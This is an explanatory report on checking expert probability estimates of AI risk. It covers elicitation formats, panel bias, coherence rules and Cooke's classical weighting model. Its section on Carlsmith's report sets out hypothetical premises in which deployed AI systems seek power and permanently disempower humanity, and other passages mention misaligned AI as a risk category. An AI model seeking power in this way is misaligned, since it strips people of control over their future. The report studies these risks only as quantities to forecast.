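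Thinking harder about a scenario may not improve an expert's estimate. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about its tournament on existential risk, FRI describes tiny probabilities as unstable, in that people mostly treat them as zero but give them too much weight once asked to consider the possibility. If so, a panel that spends an afternoon on one disaster scenario may overestimate how likely it is simply by taking it seriously.

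All the usual formats for very small probabilities can mislead people. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), which is about presenting risks to the public, recommends frequencies for probabilities under 1%, but warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X. Readers may see that 700 is bigger than 500 and conclude that a 1 in 700 chance is the larger one. In five experiments reported in *What Very Small Numbers Mean*, Cohen, Ferrell and Johnson had people convert proportions below 1% between frequencies, decimals and displays of dots. They found biases both in how people perceived the quantities and in how people translated them.

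Specialists also struggle to state probabilities. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes work with medical experts on cancer of the oesophagus. When the experts marked several probabilities on one line, they tended to space the marks attractively. Another method had them imagine 100 patients, so they couldn't express a probability between 0% and 1% as a whole number of patients. The researchers also tried lotteries, like the urn used to explain expert B's 0.05 in the toy model, but the experts found many of them hard to imagine because the situations were rare or unethical.

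Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, avoid some of this by using order-of-magnitude bands. The format still affects answers, since the list of bands is itself a set of examples, but the list at least presents 1 in 100,000 as an ordinary answer. A simple check is to ask for the same probability in two formats, some days apart, and show the expert any contradiction. Small rounding errors also matter. An expert who believes 0.5% but writes 1% has doubled the risk estimate, and the same rounding on three steps multiplies it by eight.

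### Agreement, and the lack of it

The participant in SaferAI's pilot who lowered their estimate from 75% to 30% may have corrected a misreading or given in to the group. A validator can tell which only if the organisers record why people change their answers.

Unchanged ratings can also make experts' opinions look firmer than they are. After a three-hour meeting, the OECD team invited its experts to revise their ratings. None of them went back to the survey, even though several had explained during the meeting how they would now answer differently. Baret and colleagues suspect this was partly because there were so many test questions. SaferAI's panel risked the same fatigue, since each expert had to give 200 numbers per round.

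Hemming and colleagues criticise the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the International Union for Conservation of Nature for asking expert groups to reach consensus while offering little advice on how to do it safely. But discussion doesn't always produce consensus. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and superforecasters argue about threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side moved the other much. This is mildly reassuring for a validator worried about group pressure in a large online tournament, but the reassurance doesn't extend to nine people in a video call, some of whom may be colleagues.

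### Who answered, and who employs them

Hemming and colleagues distinguish knowing a subject from the ability to apply that knowledge to new circumstances and the ability to express it, and its limits, in numbers. Organisers usually choose experts by experience, qualifications or recommendation. The studies Hemming and colleagues cite found that, in many fields, these criteria were unrelated to either ability.

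Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues drew on thought that useful estimates of AI risk also require people who understand both the threat and AI, and that such people are very rare. Murray and colleagues cite the same shortage as a reason to try language models as estimators. Baret and colleagues suggest that even a specialist in language processing may underrate AI on questions with pictures, because they may not know of recent advances in computer vision. A malware analyst who last tried a chatbot two years ago could underrate AI by more. An AI researcher may overrate how much AI helps criminals by assuming that code is the hard part of a crime. Superforecasters are a possible substitute, but Jackson and colleagues consider it an open question whether they can judge how much an AI capability helps with one technical step of an attack.

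Most people who are invited to such panels don't take part.

| Panel | Invited | Took part |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, ransomware | 43 | 9 |
| OECD, experienced computer scientists | 170 | 18 |
| Hemming and colleagues, Great Barrier Reef | 305 | 76 |

A low response rate can skew a panel's results only when experts' opinions affect whether they take part. Suppose half of 170 invited experts are worried about AI and half are not, and 20% of the worried accept but only 5% of the others. The panel would then have about 17 worried experts and 4 unworried ones, making it about 80% worried when the invited group was evenly split. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) offers an extreme case. Among 89 attendees who completed surveys before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment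 from unimpeded AI development was 70% afterwards. That audience was clearly not a cross-section of experts, but a panel recruited through the organisers' own contacts can have a milder version of the same problem. In the OECD project, people already involved had recommended 34 of the 44 experienced researchers who replied to the first email.

Most people who dropped out of the OECD survey cited a lack of time or interest. More than half of the experts offered €800 completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship. Baret and colleagues say that people in industry are often uncomfortable taking part because of business secrecy. This is a problem for surveys about AI risk, since many of the people who know the most capable systems best work for the companies that sell them.

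Anthropic instead asked its own employees. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 report on the model's testing, the company had to address whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Automated tests could no longer rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. It reported that none believed the model could be made into a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months. Five had at first answered that the model could be made into one in that time or already was one. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

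Staff are a sensible source here because they use the model every day and know what a junior researcher at Anthropic does. Contacting people whose answers look odd is also good practice, and several had pictured another threshold, which suggests the question was vague. But the employer ran the survey, and the respondents had a stake in the company. A validator would also want to know whether Anthropic questioned the other eleven as closely, because if it didn't, the follow-up could only move the count in one direction. It would be better to divide the roles as SSHAC does, with employees supplying evidence and arguing their case and people without a financial interest evaluating it. Failing that, the organisers can publish each respondent's employer and financial interests next to their first and final answers.

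### Does a better procedure give better answers?

Hemming and colleagues could check their participants' estimates because they asked about events that monitoring programmes would soon measure. They randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups and asked them 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of turtle strandings and the number of days with water above 28°C. The combined group estimates were almost always more accurate than the individual ones. Answers also improved when participants discussed the questions and estimated again, partly because the discussion revealed that they had read some questions differently.

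This is evidence for the protocol, and a validator should count it in favour of a panel that followed one. But it comes from quantities that people have recorded for years, so the participants had relevant knowledge for the procedure to draw out and combine. Nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes. A good procedure can remove misreadings and stop one dominant participant from setting the result, but it will not correct a false belief about how attackers use AI if all the experts share it. Skipping the procedure is still a serious fault, because it leaves errors in the numbers that the organisers could easily have removed.

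Forecasters can still disagree widely after a careful procedure, as FRI's tournament shows. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the specialists' was 3%, about eight times as high. Both groups had gone through the same months of structured argument, so a validator can't use the procedure to justify preferring one figure to the other.

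## Are the probabilities consistent with one another?

A validator who can't settle a dispute between experts can still check whether each expert's probabilities are coherent, meaning consistent with the rules of probability. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance of an AI-assisted blackout by the end of 2028 and a 7% chance of one by the end of 2030. The validator can tell without waiting until 2030 that at least one answer is wrong, because any blackout that happens by the end of 2028 has also happened by the end of 2030.

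The classic argument that such answers are irrational uses bets. Suppose the expert will buy or sell a ticket that pays \$1 if the event happens, at a price equal to their stated probability. A bookmaker can then guarantee that the expert loses money by selling them a 2028 ticket for 10 cents and buying a 2030 ticket from them for 7 cents. These trades leave the expert 3 cents down. If the blackout comes by 2028, both tickets pay and the payments cancel out. If it doesn't come by the end of 2030, neither ticket pays. If it comes in 2029 or 2030, the expert also owes the bookmaker \$1.

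### Checks that need no outcomes

| Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|
| A part cannot be likelier than the whole | 3% for an attack that kills over a million people, 2% for one that kills over a thousand |
| A longer period cannot carry less total risk | 10% by 2028, 7% by 2030 |
| A more capable AI system should not lower an attacker's chances without a reason | 30% if the AI solves only easy tasks, 20% if it also solves hard ones |
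| A chain of conditional estimates should match a direct estimate of the whole | 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for the three steps of an attack, but 0.1 for the attack |

The rule about capability is a claim about the world, so an expert can have a good reason to break it. For example, defenders might respond to a stronger system, or its developer might guard it better. Few such reasons applied to SaferAI's panel, because SaferAI's risk models assume unrestricted access and defenders who don't respond. SaferAI therefore holds that a harder task should never get a lower uplift estimate than an easier one. Its language-model estimators sometimes broke this rule.

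The numbers in the last row belong to expert A from the toy model, with a direct estimate added. A's steps multiply to 0.02, but A's direct estimate for the attack is 0.1, so at least one of the four numbers has to change. If A wants to keep the direct estimate and the first two steps, the third step must rise from 0.1 to 0.5. The rules of probability don't determine which number A should change. The validator should return the contradiction to A, because an analyst who quietly rescales the answers replaces the expert's opinion with their own.

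These checks are more informative when the expert answers related questions separately, such as in different rounds. SaferAI showed its experts all the task descriptions at once, and acknowledges in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that this may have nudged them towards steadily rising estimates. Most people who see 2028 and 2030 on the same page will give a higher number for 2030, even if they haven't thought about either date.

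### Odd answers on the SaferAI panel

SaferAI found two strange sets of answers among its nine human experts. For one factor, an expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline SaferAI had supplied. SaferAI suspects that the expert ignored the baseline, which is plausible, but the answer doesn't break any rule of probability. The expert may have thought the baseline was too high, or that AI would hinder the attackers. If the expert overlooked the baseline, they can correct the figure. If they rejected it, they and the organisers disagree about the baseline, and the expert's other answers for that factor may also assume a different one.

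The effect on the total is modest. Cutting one factor to a third of its value cuts that expert's product to a third, but each expert supplies only a ninth of the simulation's draws. If the nine experts would otherwise have had the same total, the average falls by about 7%.

Another expert gave identical estimates for every task on one factor. This is coherent, and for some factors it is sensible. Whether a victim pays a ransom, for example, may have little to do with how hard a hacking puzzle the attackers' AI can solve. Identical answers would be much harder to defend for a factor such as breaking into a server, and fatigue would be an obvious possible explanation. The expert's written reasons should show whether the answers reflected deliberate judgment or fatigue.

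SaferAI also checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. It calculated the rank correlation between the width of the range and that distance across the expert's estimates. The correlation is 1 if the range always widens as the distance grows, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. SaferAI calls this score "coherence to consensus", but it does not measure coherence in the sense used here. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. SaferAI reasons that an expert who is far from their colleagues should be less certain, so a low score may be a sign of systematic over- or underconfidence.

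That reasoning works only if all the experts have the same information, as SaferAI says. A former ransomware negotiator might know from experience how often victims pay. If her colleagues are guessing, her estimate should be far from their average and her range should be narrow, which would lower her score. When an expert scores low, it is better to read their explanations closely than to give their answers less weight. SaferAI adds that all the experts might be far from the true value.

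### Eighteen risks at 10%

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least \$100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy. Assuming governments and companies take no new measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome.

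It is tempting to conclude that the experts consider some AI catastrophe by 2030 almost certain, but the figures don't support that. For any set of events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

largest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one happens) ≤ the smaller of 1 and (p₁ + … + pₙ)

Suppose each of the 18 risks has a probability of 10%. If they overlap completely, so that all 18 catastrophes happen or none does, the chance of at least one is 10%. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. It could be as high as 100%, because the 18 probabilities sum to 180%. Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that they did not assess this joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated.

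Some of the risk categories overlap by definition. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" (21.0%) and "dangerous capabilities" (21.5%). Misaligned AI, at roughly 17%, also overlaps with dangerous capabilities. If weapons and misalignment both fell entirely within dangerous capabilities, the chance of either could be no more than 21.5%. Almost every future with a misalignment catastrophe would then also have to contain a weapons catastrophe, which is hard to believe. But the experts may not have assumed full overlap, since an army's autonomous weapons, for instance, might count only as weapons. Different groups of experts also rated each risk, so a validator could ask them about the figures but couldn't conclude from the figures alone that any expert had contradicted themselves.

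The choice of summary statistic also affects what readers can infer. Saeri and colleagues published means. A mean of 10% could come from a panel in which everyone says 10%, or from one in which nine out of ten say 2% and the rest say 82%. They report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so the mean may be well above the typical answer. In a recent survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the mean probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 18.3%, well above the median of 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

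One advantage of means is that if every expert in a fixed group is coherent, their average probability of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than their average for any single risk. For the experts who rated dangerous capabilities, the average probability of at least one AI catastrophe by 2030 should therefore be at least 21.5%. This minimum doesn't necessarily apply to the whole panel, because experts rated only the risks in their own fields, and the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

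MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* correctly labels the figures as the experts' mean probability. But MIT's *Severity & Concern*, which presents the same data interactively on the project's website, describes the bars as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic". No expert chose a single level, so this description wrongly implies that about a fifth of the experts expect a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and the rest don't. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so a validator can calculate the medians to determine how typical the means are.

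The scale also stops experts from expressing some beliefs. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that "severe" financial losses end at \$10 billion and "catastrophic" ones begin at \$100 billion, so no level fits a \$50 billion loss. The catastrophic level also covers very different events. The chance of a million deaths can't exceed the probability given for the whole level, but it could be far lower. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

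### Every task, but not every job

Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys have given inconsistent dates for full automation. AI Impacts asks them when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, which its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines as when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks when all occupations will be fully automatable. Since jobs are made up of tasks, the date for all jobs should be no later than the date for all tasks, but in every edition it has been decades later.

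| Survey | Year with a 50% chance: all tasks | Year with a 50% chance: all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The occupations date for 2016 comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put it 122 years away. The dates for 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024). For the newest survey, AI Impacts collected answers from 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio reports that the survey team can't clearly explain the gap but thinks the different definitions and question formats may contribute.

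AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves. But the answers of large groups from the same profession should not differ by half a century unless the questions make them think of different things. Perhaps respondents think of the kind of tests on which AI keeps improving when asked about "every task", and of judges, nurses and priests when asked about "every occupation". They may also be thinking of when society will let machines take over those jobs, although the question asks when machines could do them. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wonders whether respondents expect humanity to have machines that do everything better and then leave them idle for generations.

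Some of the precision in these dates comes from the analysts, because each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgment. If a respondent's three probabilities are all below 50%, the analysts extrapolate the 50% year from the curve. This could affect the occupations dates more, because they are further away, but it is unlikely to explain a gap that has appeared in four surveys.

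The gap matters less for a risk model that covers only the next few years. In the 2023 results, the answers to the two questions were ten years apart for a 10% chance (2027 and 2037) and 69 years apart for a 50% chance. A modeller who needs a date for very capable AI should still run the model with each question's answers, because the disagreement is unexplained and using only the tasks question would build one side of it into the result.

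### Carlsmith's six premises

A long chain of conditional probabilities can be coherent and still mislead. The best-known such chain in AI risk is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. To estimate the chance that AI systems would take power from humanity by 2070, he gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

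| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make and carry out plans | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over \$1 trillion of damage | 65% |
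| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Reviewers of the report gave their own estimates, which ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a factor of almost four million. As in the toy model, multiplication widens the disagreement. A reviewer would reach 77% by giving each premise about 96%, and 0.00002% by giving each just under 8%. The breakdown is still useful, because two people who disagree about the total can see which premise they disagree about most.

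Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, argues that this method can make almost anything look unlikely if someone divides it into enough stages and gives each a moderate probability. He calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination. That one result can't show that 2% was wrong, but Silver's method looks suspect, because a candidate who has survived four stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chances at the fifth should be well above 50%.

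Yudkowsky also thinks people are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%. If an expert believes each of six premises is 95% likely but writes 85% to seem modest, the combined probability falls from 74% to 38%. Finally, he objects that the outcome may happen by a route that skips one of the stages.

Defenders of decomposition can reply that the multiplication is correct if the conditional probabilities are, and that someone who estimates the total directly still has to make these judgments, just without stating them. The bias can also go the other way. Suppose an expert lists six safeguards, says that all of them must hold to avoid catastrophe, and gives each an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then only about 26%, which puts the risk at about 74%. An expert who also puts the total risk at 5% has contradicted themselves, probably by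 assuming that every safeguard is necessary.

I find the objection most convincing as a reason to test a chain, and there are practical ways to do that.

One way to check consistency is to merge two premises and ask a different group the combined question. Carlsmith's probabilities for his fourth and fifth premises multiply to 26%. If people who see the two as a single question typically answer 40%, splitting the question has probably changed the answer.

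Another check is to compare the product of the probabilities in the chain with a direct estimate of the total risk. In SaferAI's models, an attack fails if any step fails, so the two should be equal. Carlsmith's premises are together sufficient for a catastrophe, but one could also happen in other ways, so his product is only a minimum. An expert who accepts his 5% cannot consistently estimate the total risk at 2%. A direct estimate of 15% is consistent, but the expert should be able to describe the other routes that make up the extra ten percentage points.

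### Coherent and wrong

An expert can pass all these checks and still be badly wrong. Suppose an expert believes that AI can't help anyone with hands-on laboratory work. They give every biological attack a low probability, raise it slightly for longer periods and stronger AI systems, and make a direct estimate that exactly matches their chain. If the belief is false, all the numbers are too low, and their agreement makes the mistake harder to notice. In the toy model, Experts A and C each give a total that is consistent with their own steps, but at most one of those totals can be close to the truth.

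Fixing a contradiction can make an estimate worse. The probabilities A gave for the steps multiplied to 0.02, but A's direct estimate was 0.1, so the validator was right to send the answers back. If the true chance is 0.1 and A responds by lowering the direct estimate to 0.02, A's answers become coherent, but A has discarded the only accurate estimate for the whole attack.

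## How do seed questions measure an expert's calibration?

An expert's answers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong, and a validator can detect this only by comparing some of them with facts. No such facts are available for an AI catastrophe, but the validator can ask the same expert other questions from the same field whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. These are called seed questions, and the questions whose answers go into the risk model are called target questions.

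Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for weighting experts based on this idea and published it in a 1991 book. He named it the classical model because it treats each expert as a hypothesis and tests that hypothesis with classical statistics. Scientists on Montserrat relied on it during a long volcanic eruption, and others have used it to study nuclear accidents, food-borne disease and sea-level rise.

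Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every seed and target question. The analyst scores each expert on the seeds, turns the scores into weights, and uses the weights to average the experts' distributions for the targets. The weighting assumes that an expert who does well on the seeds will also do well on the targets.

### Scoring ten answers

The three quantiles divide the possible values of a quantity into four intervals. For a well-calibrated expert, the truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, from the lowest interval to the highest. Write these expected shares as p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), and let s₁ to s₄ be the shares of the N seed questions in which the truth actually fell in each interval. The mismatch between the two is

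M = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

This is zero if the shares match exactly, and an empty interval adds nothing to the sum. For a well-calibrated expert with many independent seeds, 2N × M roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve that describes how large such mismatches get by luck. The calibration score is the p-value of that test:

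C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × M)

C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so a higher C is better.

Suppose Expert D answers ten seed questions and the true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the four intervals. Then M = 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45), which is about 0.044. With N = 10, 2N × M is 0.89 and C is 0.83. Expert F's true values fall 3, 2, 2 and 3, so F's 90% ranges missed the true value six times out of ten. For F, M is about 0.75, 2N × M is 15.0, and C is 0.0018. D's score is roughly 460 times F's.

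D's score of 0.83 is the highest possible with ten seed questions, as Hanea and Nane (2021) point out in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, because half a truth can't fall below the 5% quantile. A score of 1 requires at least twenty questions. They also describe an expert, E, whose ranges are the same as D's but whose median is exactly right on four of the ten questions. E scores only 0.39 because, by convention, a truth that equals the median counts as falling in the interval below it, so E's counts become 1, 6, 2 and 1.

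E's case is artificial, but it shows that the score depends only on which interval the truth fell in, so an expert who misses by 1% gets the same penalty as one who misses by a factor of a thousand. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into the gap between two fairly high scores like D's and E's. A score below about 0.05 is a more serious warning.

### Narrow ranges and the final weight

An expert could be well calibrated and still useless, for example by giving enormous ranges for everything. The classical model therefore has a second score, for information. For each question, the analyst takes the lowest and highest values that anyone on the panel gave (and the truth, if known) and usually extends this range by 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the range that an expert's four intervals take up, the information score for that question is

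0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

The analyst averages this score over the seed questions. In Hanea and Nane's examples, which use percentages from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and quantiles of 5, 15 and 25 score about 1.2. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15 even though they span 60 points, because 45% of the probability lies between 15 and 17. For quantities that span more than about four orders of magnitude, analysts measure the range on a logarithmic scale.

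An expert's weight, before the analyst rescales the weights to add up to 1, is

w = C × (average information score) if C is at least α, and 0 otherwise

where α is a cut-off. Suppose D gives fairly wide ranges, with an average information score of 0.55, and the other two score 1.2. (E's ranges now have to be narrower than D's, but her counts stay the same.) With the cut-off low enough to admit everyone, the weights are:

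| Expert | Truths in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 49% | 33% |
| E | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 0.47 | 51% | 33% |
| F | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.2 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 33% |

F's narrow ranges barely help, while E's move her ahead of D. The method is designed so that calibration determines which experts get substantial weight, and information distinguishes between experts who are about equally well calibrated.

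The change can greatly affect the answer to a target question. Suppose D, E and F put the chance that a year's damage exceeds \$1 billion at 2%, 4% and 30%. The panel's answer is 12% with equal weights and about 3% with the weights in the table.

To choose the cut-off, the analyst scores the weighted average of the experts' distributions as if it were another expert, which is possible because the average also implies quantiles for every seed question. The analyst tries each expert's calibration score as the cut-off, dropping experts one by one starting with the worst calibrated, and keeps the average with the highest product of calibration and information. That average often includes only one or two experts.

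### Why honest answers should pay

Experts whose answers are weighted have a reason to misstate their beliefs if doing so would raise their influence. Suppose an analyst scores each expert by the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, and weights experts in proportion to their scores. An expert who thinks an event is 70% likely, and says so, expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she claims to be certain, she expects 0.7, so this rule rewards exaggeration. A scoring rule is "strictly proper" if an expert gets the best expected score only by stating her true beliefs.

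Under the classical model, an expert who states narrower ranges than she believes gains information but risks more misses. This usually lowers her overall score, because information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude (Colson and Cooke, 2018, *Expert Elicitation*). With enough seed questions, it always lowers her expected score. If her stated quantiles differ from her real ones, she should expect the mismatch M to persist, so 2N × M grows with N and C falls towards zero. If she is honest, she expects M to shrink about as fast as N grows, so her expected score stays above zero.

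*Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) gives the formal proof. It assumes that the questions are independent and that the information score stays within fixed limits, and Cooke says that strict properness requires the cut-off. The result is also asymptotic, meaning that it holds in the limit as the number of seed questions grows. An expert who answers only ten therefore has good reason to be honest, but no guarantee that honesty is her best strategy.

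The rule can penalise dishonesty only on questions that someone will score, so an expert who recognises the seeds can answer those honestly and slant her answers to the targets. Hanea and Nane expect experts to recognise seeds about past events, while seeds about things that nobody has measured yet may pass for targets, so a validator should prefer the second kind. The "item weights" version of the method makes this problem worse. An expert's weight on each question then depends on how narrow her range is for that question, so she could gain influence over a target by feigning confidence about it, and nobody would ever learn the true answer and correct her.

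### How experts score in practice

Most experts score badly. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) collected 49 studies from 2006 onwards, in which 516 experts answered seed questions from their own fields. Only 133 of them, about a quarter, had calibration scores above 0.05. If all 516 had been well calibrated, roughly 95% would have scored above that level. In an earlier set of 33 of these studies, Colson and Cooke found that about a third of the experts scored below 0.0001, far worse than F.

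Their main example is a panel of nine experts on the Great Lakes. The target questions asked what fishing and other benefits of the lakes would have been worth if ships had never brought in invasive species, which nobody can observe. The thirteen seed questions asked about things like the 2006 commercial fish catch, before the official figures were out. All nine experts had strong professional qualifications, but their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to 0.000000002. The classical model gave one expert 65% of the weight, another 35%, and the other seven none.

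The equally weighted combination scored 0.044 for calibration, and the performance-weighted one scored 0.93. Their median estimates of the damage were similar, but the equally weighted combination's 90% ranges were on average 34% wider.

Combining experts' estimates improves calibration however the experts are weighted. Hanea and Nane combined the experts in each of 74 studies in three ways, one with equal weights and two with weights based on performance. Only 6.7% of the combinations had calibration scores below 0.05, compared with 73% of the individual experts in an older set of studies. If a developer relied on a single expert, a validator should object to that before arguing about weights.

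### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, published the results of 45 panels, covering 521 experts and more than 67,000 elicited distributions. They scored each combination by multiplying its calibration and information scores, but they used the same seed questions that had set the weights, so the scores did not test the weights on new questions. Later work therefore used cross-validation, setting the weights on some of the seed questions and scoring the combination on the rest.

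| Studies | Scored on | Result for performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| 45 panels up to 2006 | The seeds that set the weights | Ahead of both equal weights and the best expert in 27; identical to the best expert in 15 |
| 33 studies, 2006 to 2015 | The seeds that set the weights | Ahead of equal weights in 31 |
| The same 33 | Seeds held back | Ahead of equal weights in 26 |
| 49 studies, 2006 to 2019, including the 33 | Seeds held back | Ahead of equal weights in 42 |

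For the last row, Cooke and colleagues used about 80% of each study's seeds to set the weights and the rest to test them, and repeated this for every possible split. A study with ten seeds has 45 such splits, each with eight seeds for setting the weights and two for testing. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result as lopsided as 42 out of 49 would be about one in five million. The performance-weighted combination scored 1.63 times as high as the other on average (geometric mean).

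Performance weighting scored higher overall only because its distributions were narrower, though. On the held-out seed questions, the equally weighted combinations were slightly better calibrated, with an average calibration score of 0.54 against 0.43. Giving up some calibration for narrower distributions is sensible for someone planning a fishery, but someone who mainly fears the upper tail may not want to. A validator should look at calibration and informativeness separately before accepting their product as the measure of success.

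Cooke and colleagues also measured how close the median was to the true value, something the weights are not designed to improve. They compared three combinations with a simple average of the experts' medians.

| Combination | How much closer to the truth, as reported | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, median of the averaged distributions | 29% | 22% |
| Performance weights, average of the medians | 43% | 30% |
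| Performance weights, median of the averaged distributions | 58% | 37% |

The reported percentages are based on ratios of errors, so "58% closer" means that the simple average's typical error was 1.58 times as large as the better method's. The better method therefore cut the error by 37%. Part of that gain comes from averaging whole distributions instead of medians, which cuts the error by 22% even with equal weights. Changing from equal to performance weights then cuts the remaining error by about 18%, which is useful but much less than the headline figure. As far as the description shows, these errors were also measured on the seed questions that set the weights, so some of the gain may not carry over to new questions.

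### Are the differences between experts just luck?

With ten questions each, someone on a panel will score highest even if nobody is really better than anyone else. To test for this, Cooke and colleagues took the panel's answers to each seed question and randomly distributed them among imaginary experts, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of different people's answers. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies.

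Shuffling leaves the panel's total number of misses unchanged but spreads them across the experts. If one real expert is careful and four are overconfident, shuffling erases the careful expert's good score, and the average calibration score tends to fall. If the experts differed only by luck, shuffling should change little, and the real panel's average should beat 95% of the shuffled ones in only two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, and it beat the median shuffled panel in 42.

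This is strong evidence that some experts state their uncertainty better than others, but the finding doesn't hold for every panel. The researchers roughly calculate that someone who ruled out luck as the explanation for the differences in all 49 panels would be wrong about ten times.

Cooke and colleagues go further and argue that anyone who weights experts equally is committed to the view that the differences in their performance are luck. That seems too strong, because a person can believe that some experts are better than others and still doubt that ten seed questions will show which ones. The test shows that experts differ, but whether a particular study has identified the better ones depends on its seed questions.

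### Too few seeds, or the wrong ones

Studies usually use ten seeds, which is a small sample. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges really contain the truth only 70% of the time. On ten independent questions, she will miss two or fewer about 38% of the time, and could then score as well as D. A perfectly calibrated expert will miss three or more about 7% of the time. Hanea and Nane show by simulation that the chi-square curve is also a poor approximation with ten questions. Cooke originally advised using eight to ten seeds, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least fifteen for a study with up to 35 target questions and a day or more of workshop time.

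Results can also depend on which seeds the analyst chose. In a Dutch study of property investment, the classical model gave all the weight to one portfolio manager. Cooke and Goossens removed each of the sixteen seeds in turn. Eight of these removals changed the combined distributions about as much as the experts differed from one another. Each of the eight pushed a second manager's calibration below a third's, which changed which experts met the cut-off.

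A 2018 study of melting ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues calculated the experts' weights from every possible set of 13 seeds, 560 sets in all. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which three seeds were left out. Cooke and colleagues rightly conclude that cross-validation supports the method in general but can't confirm the weights in any one study, which limits its use to a validator who has only a single study to judge.

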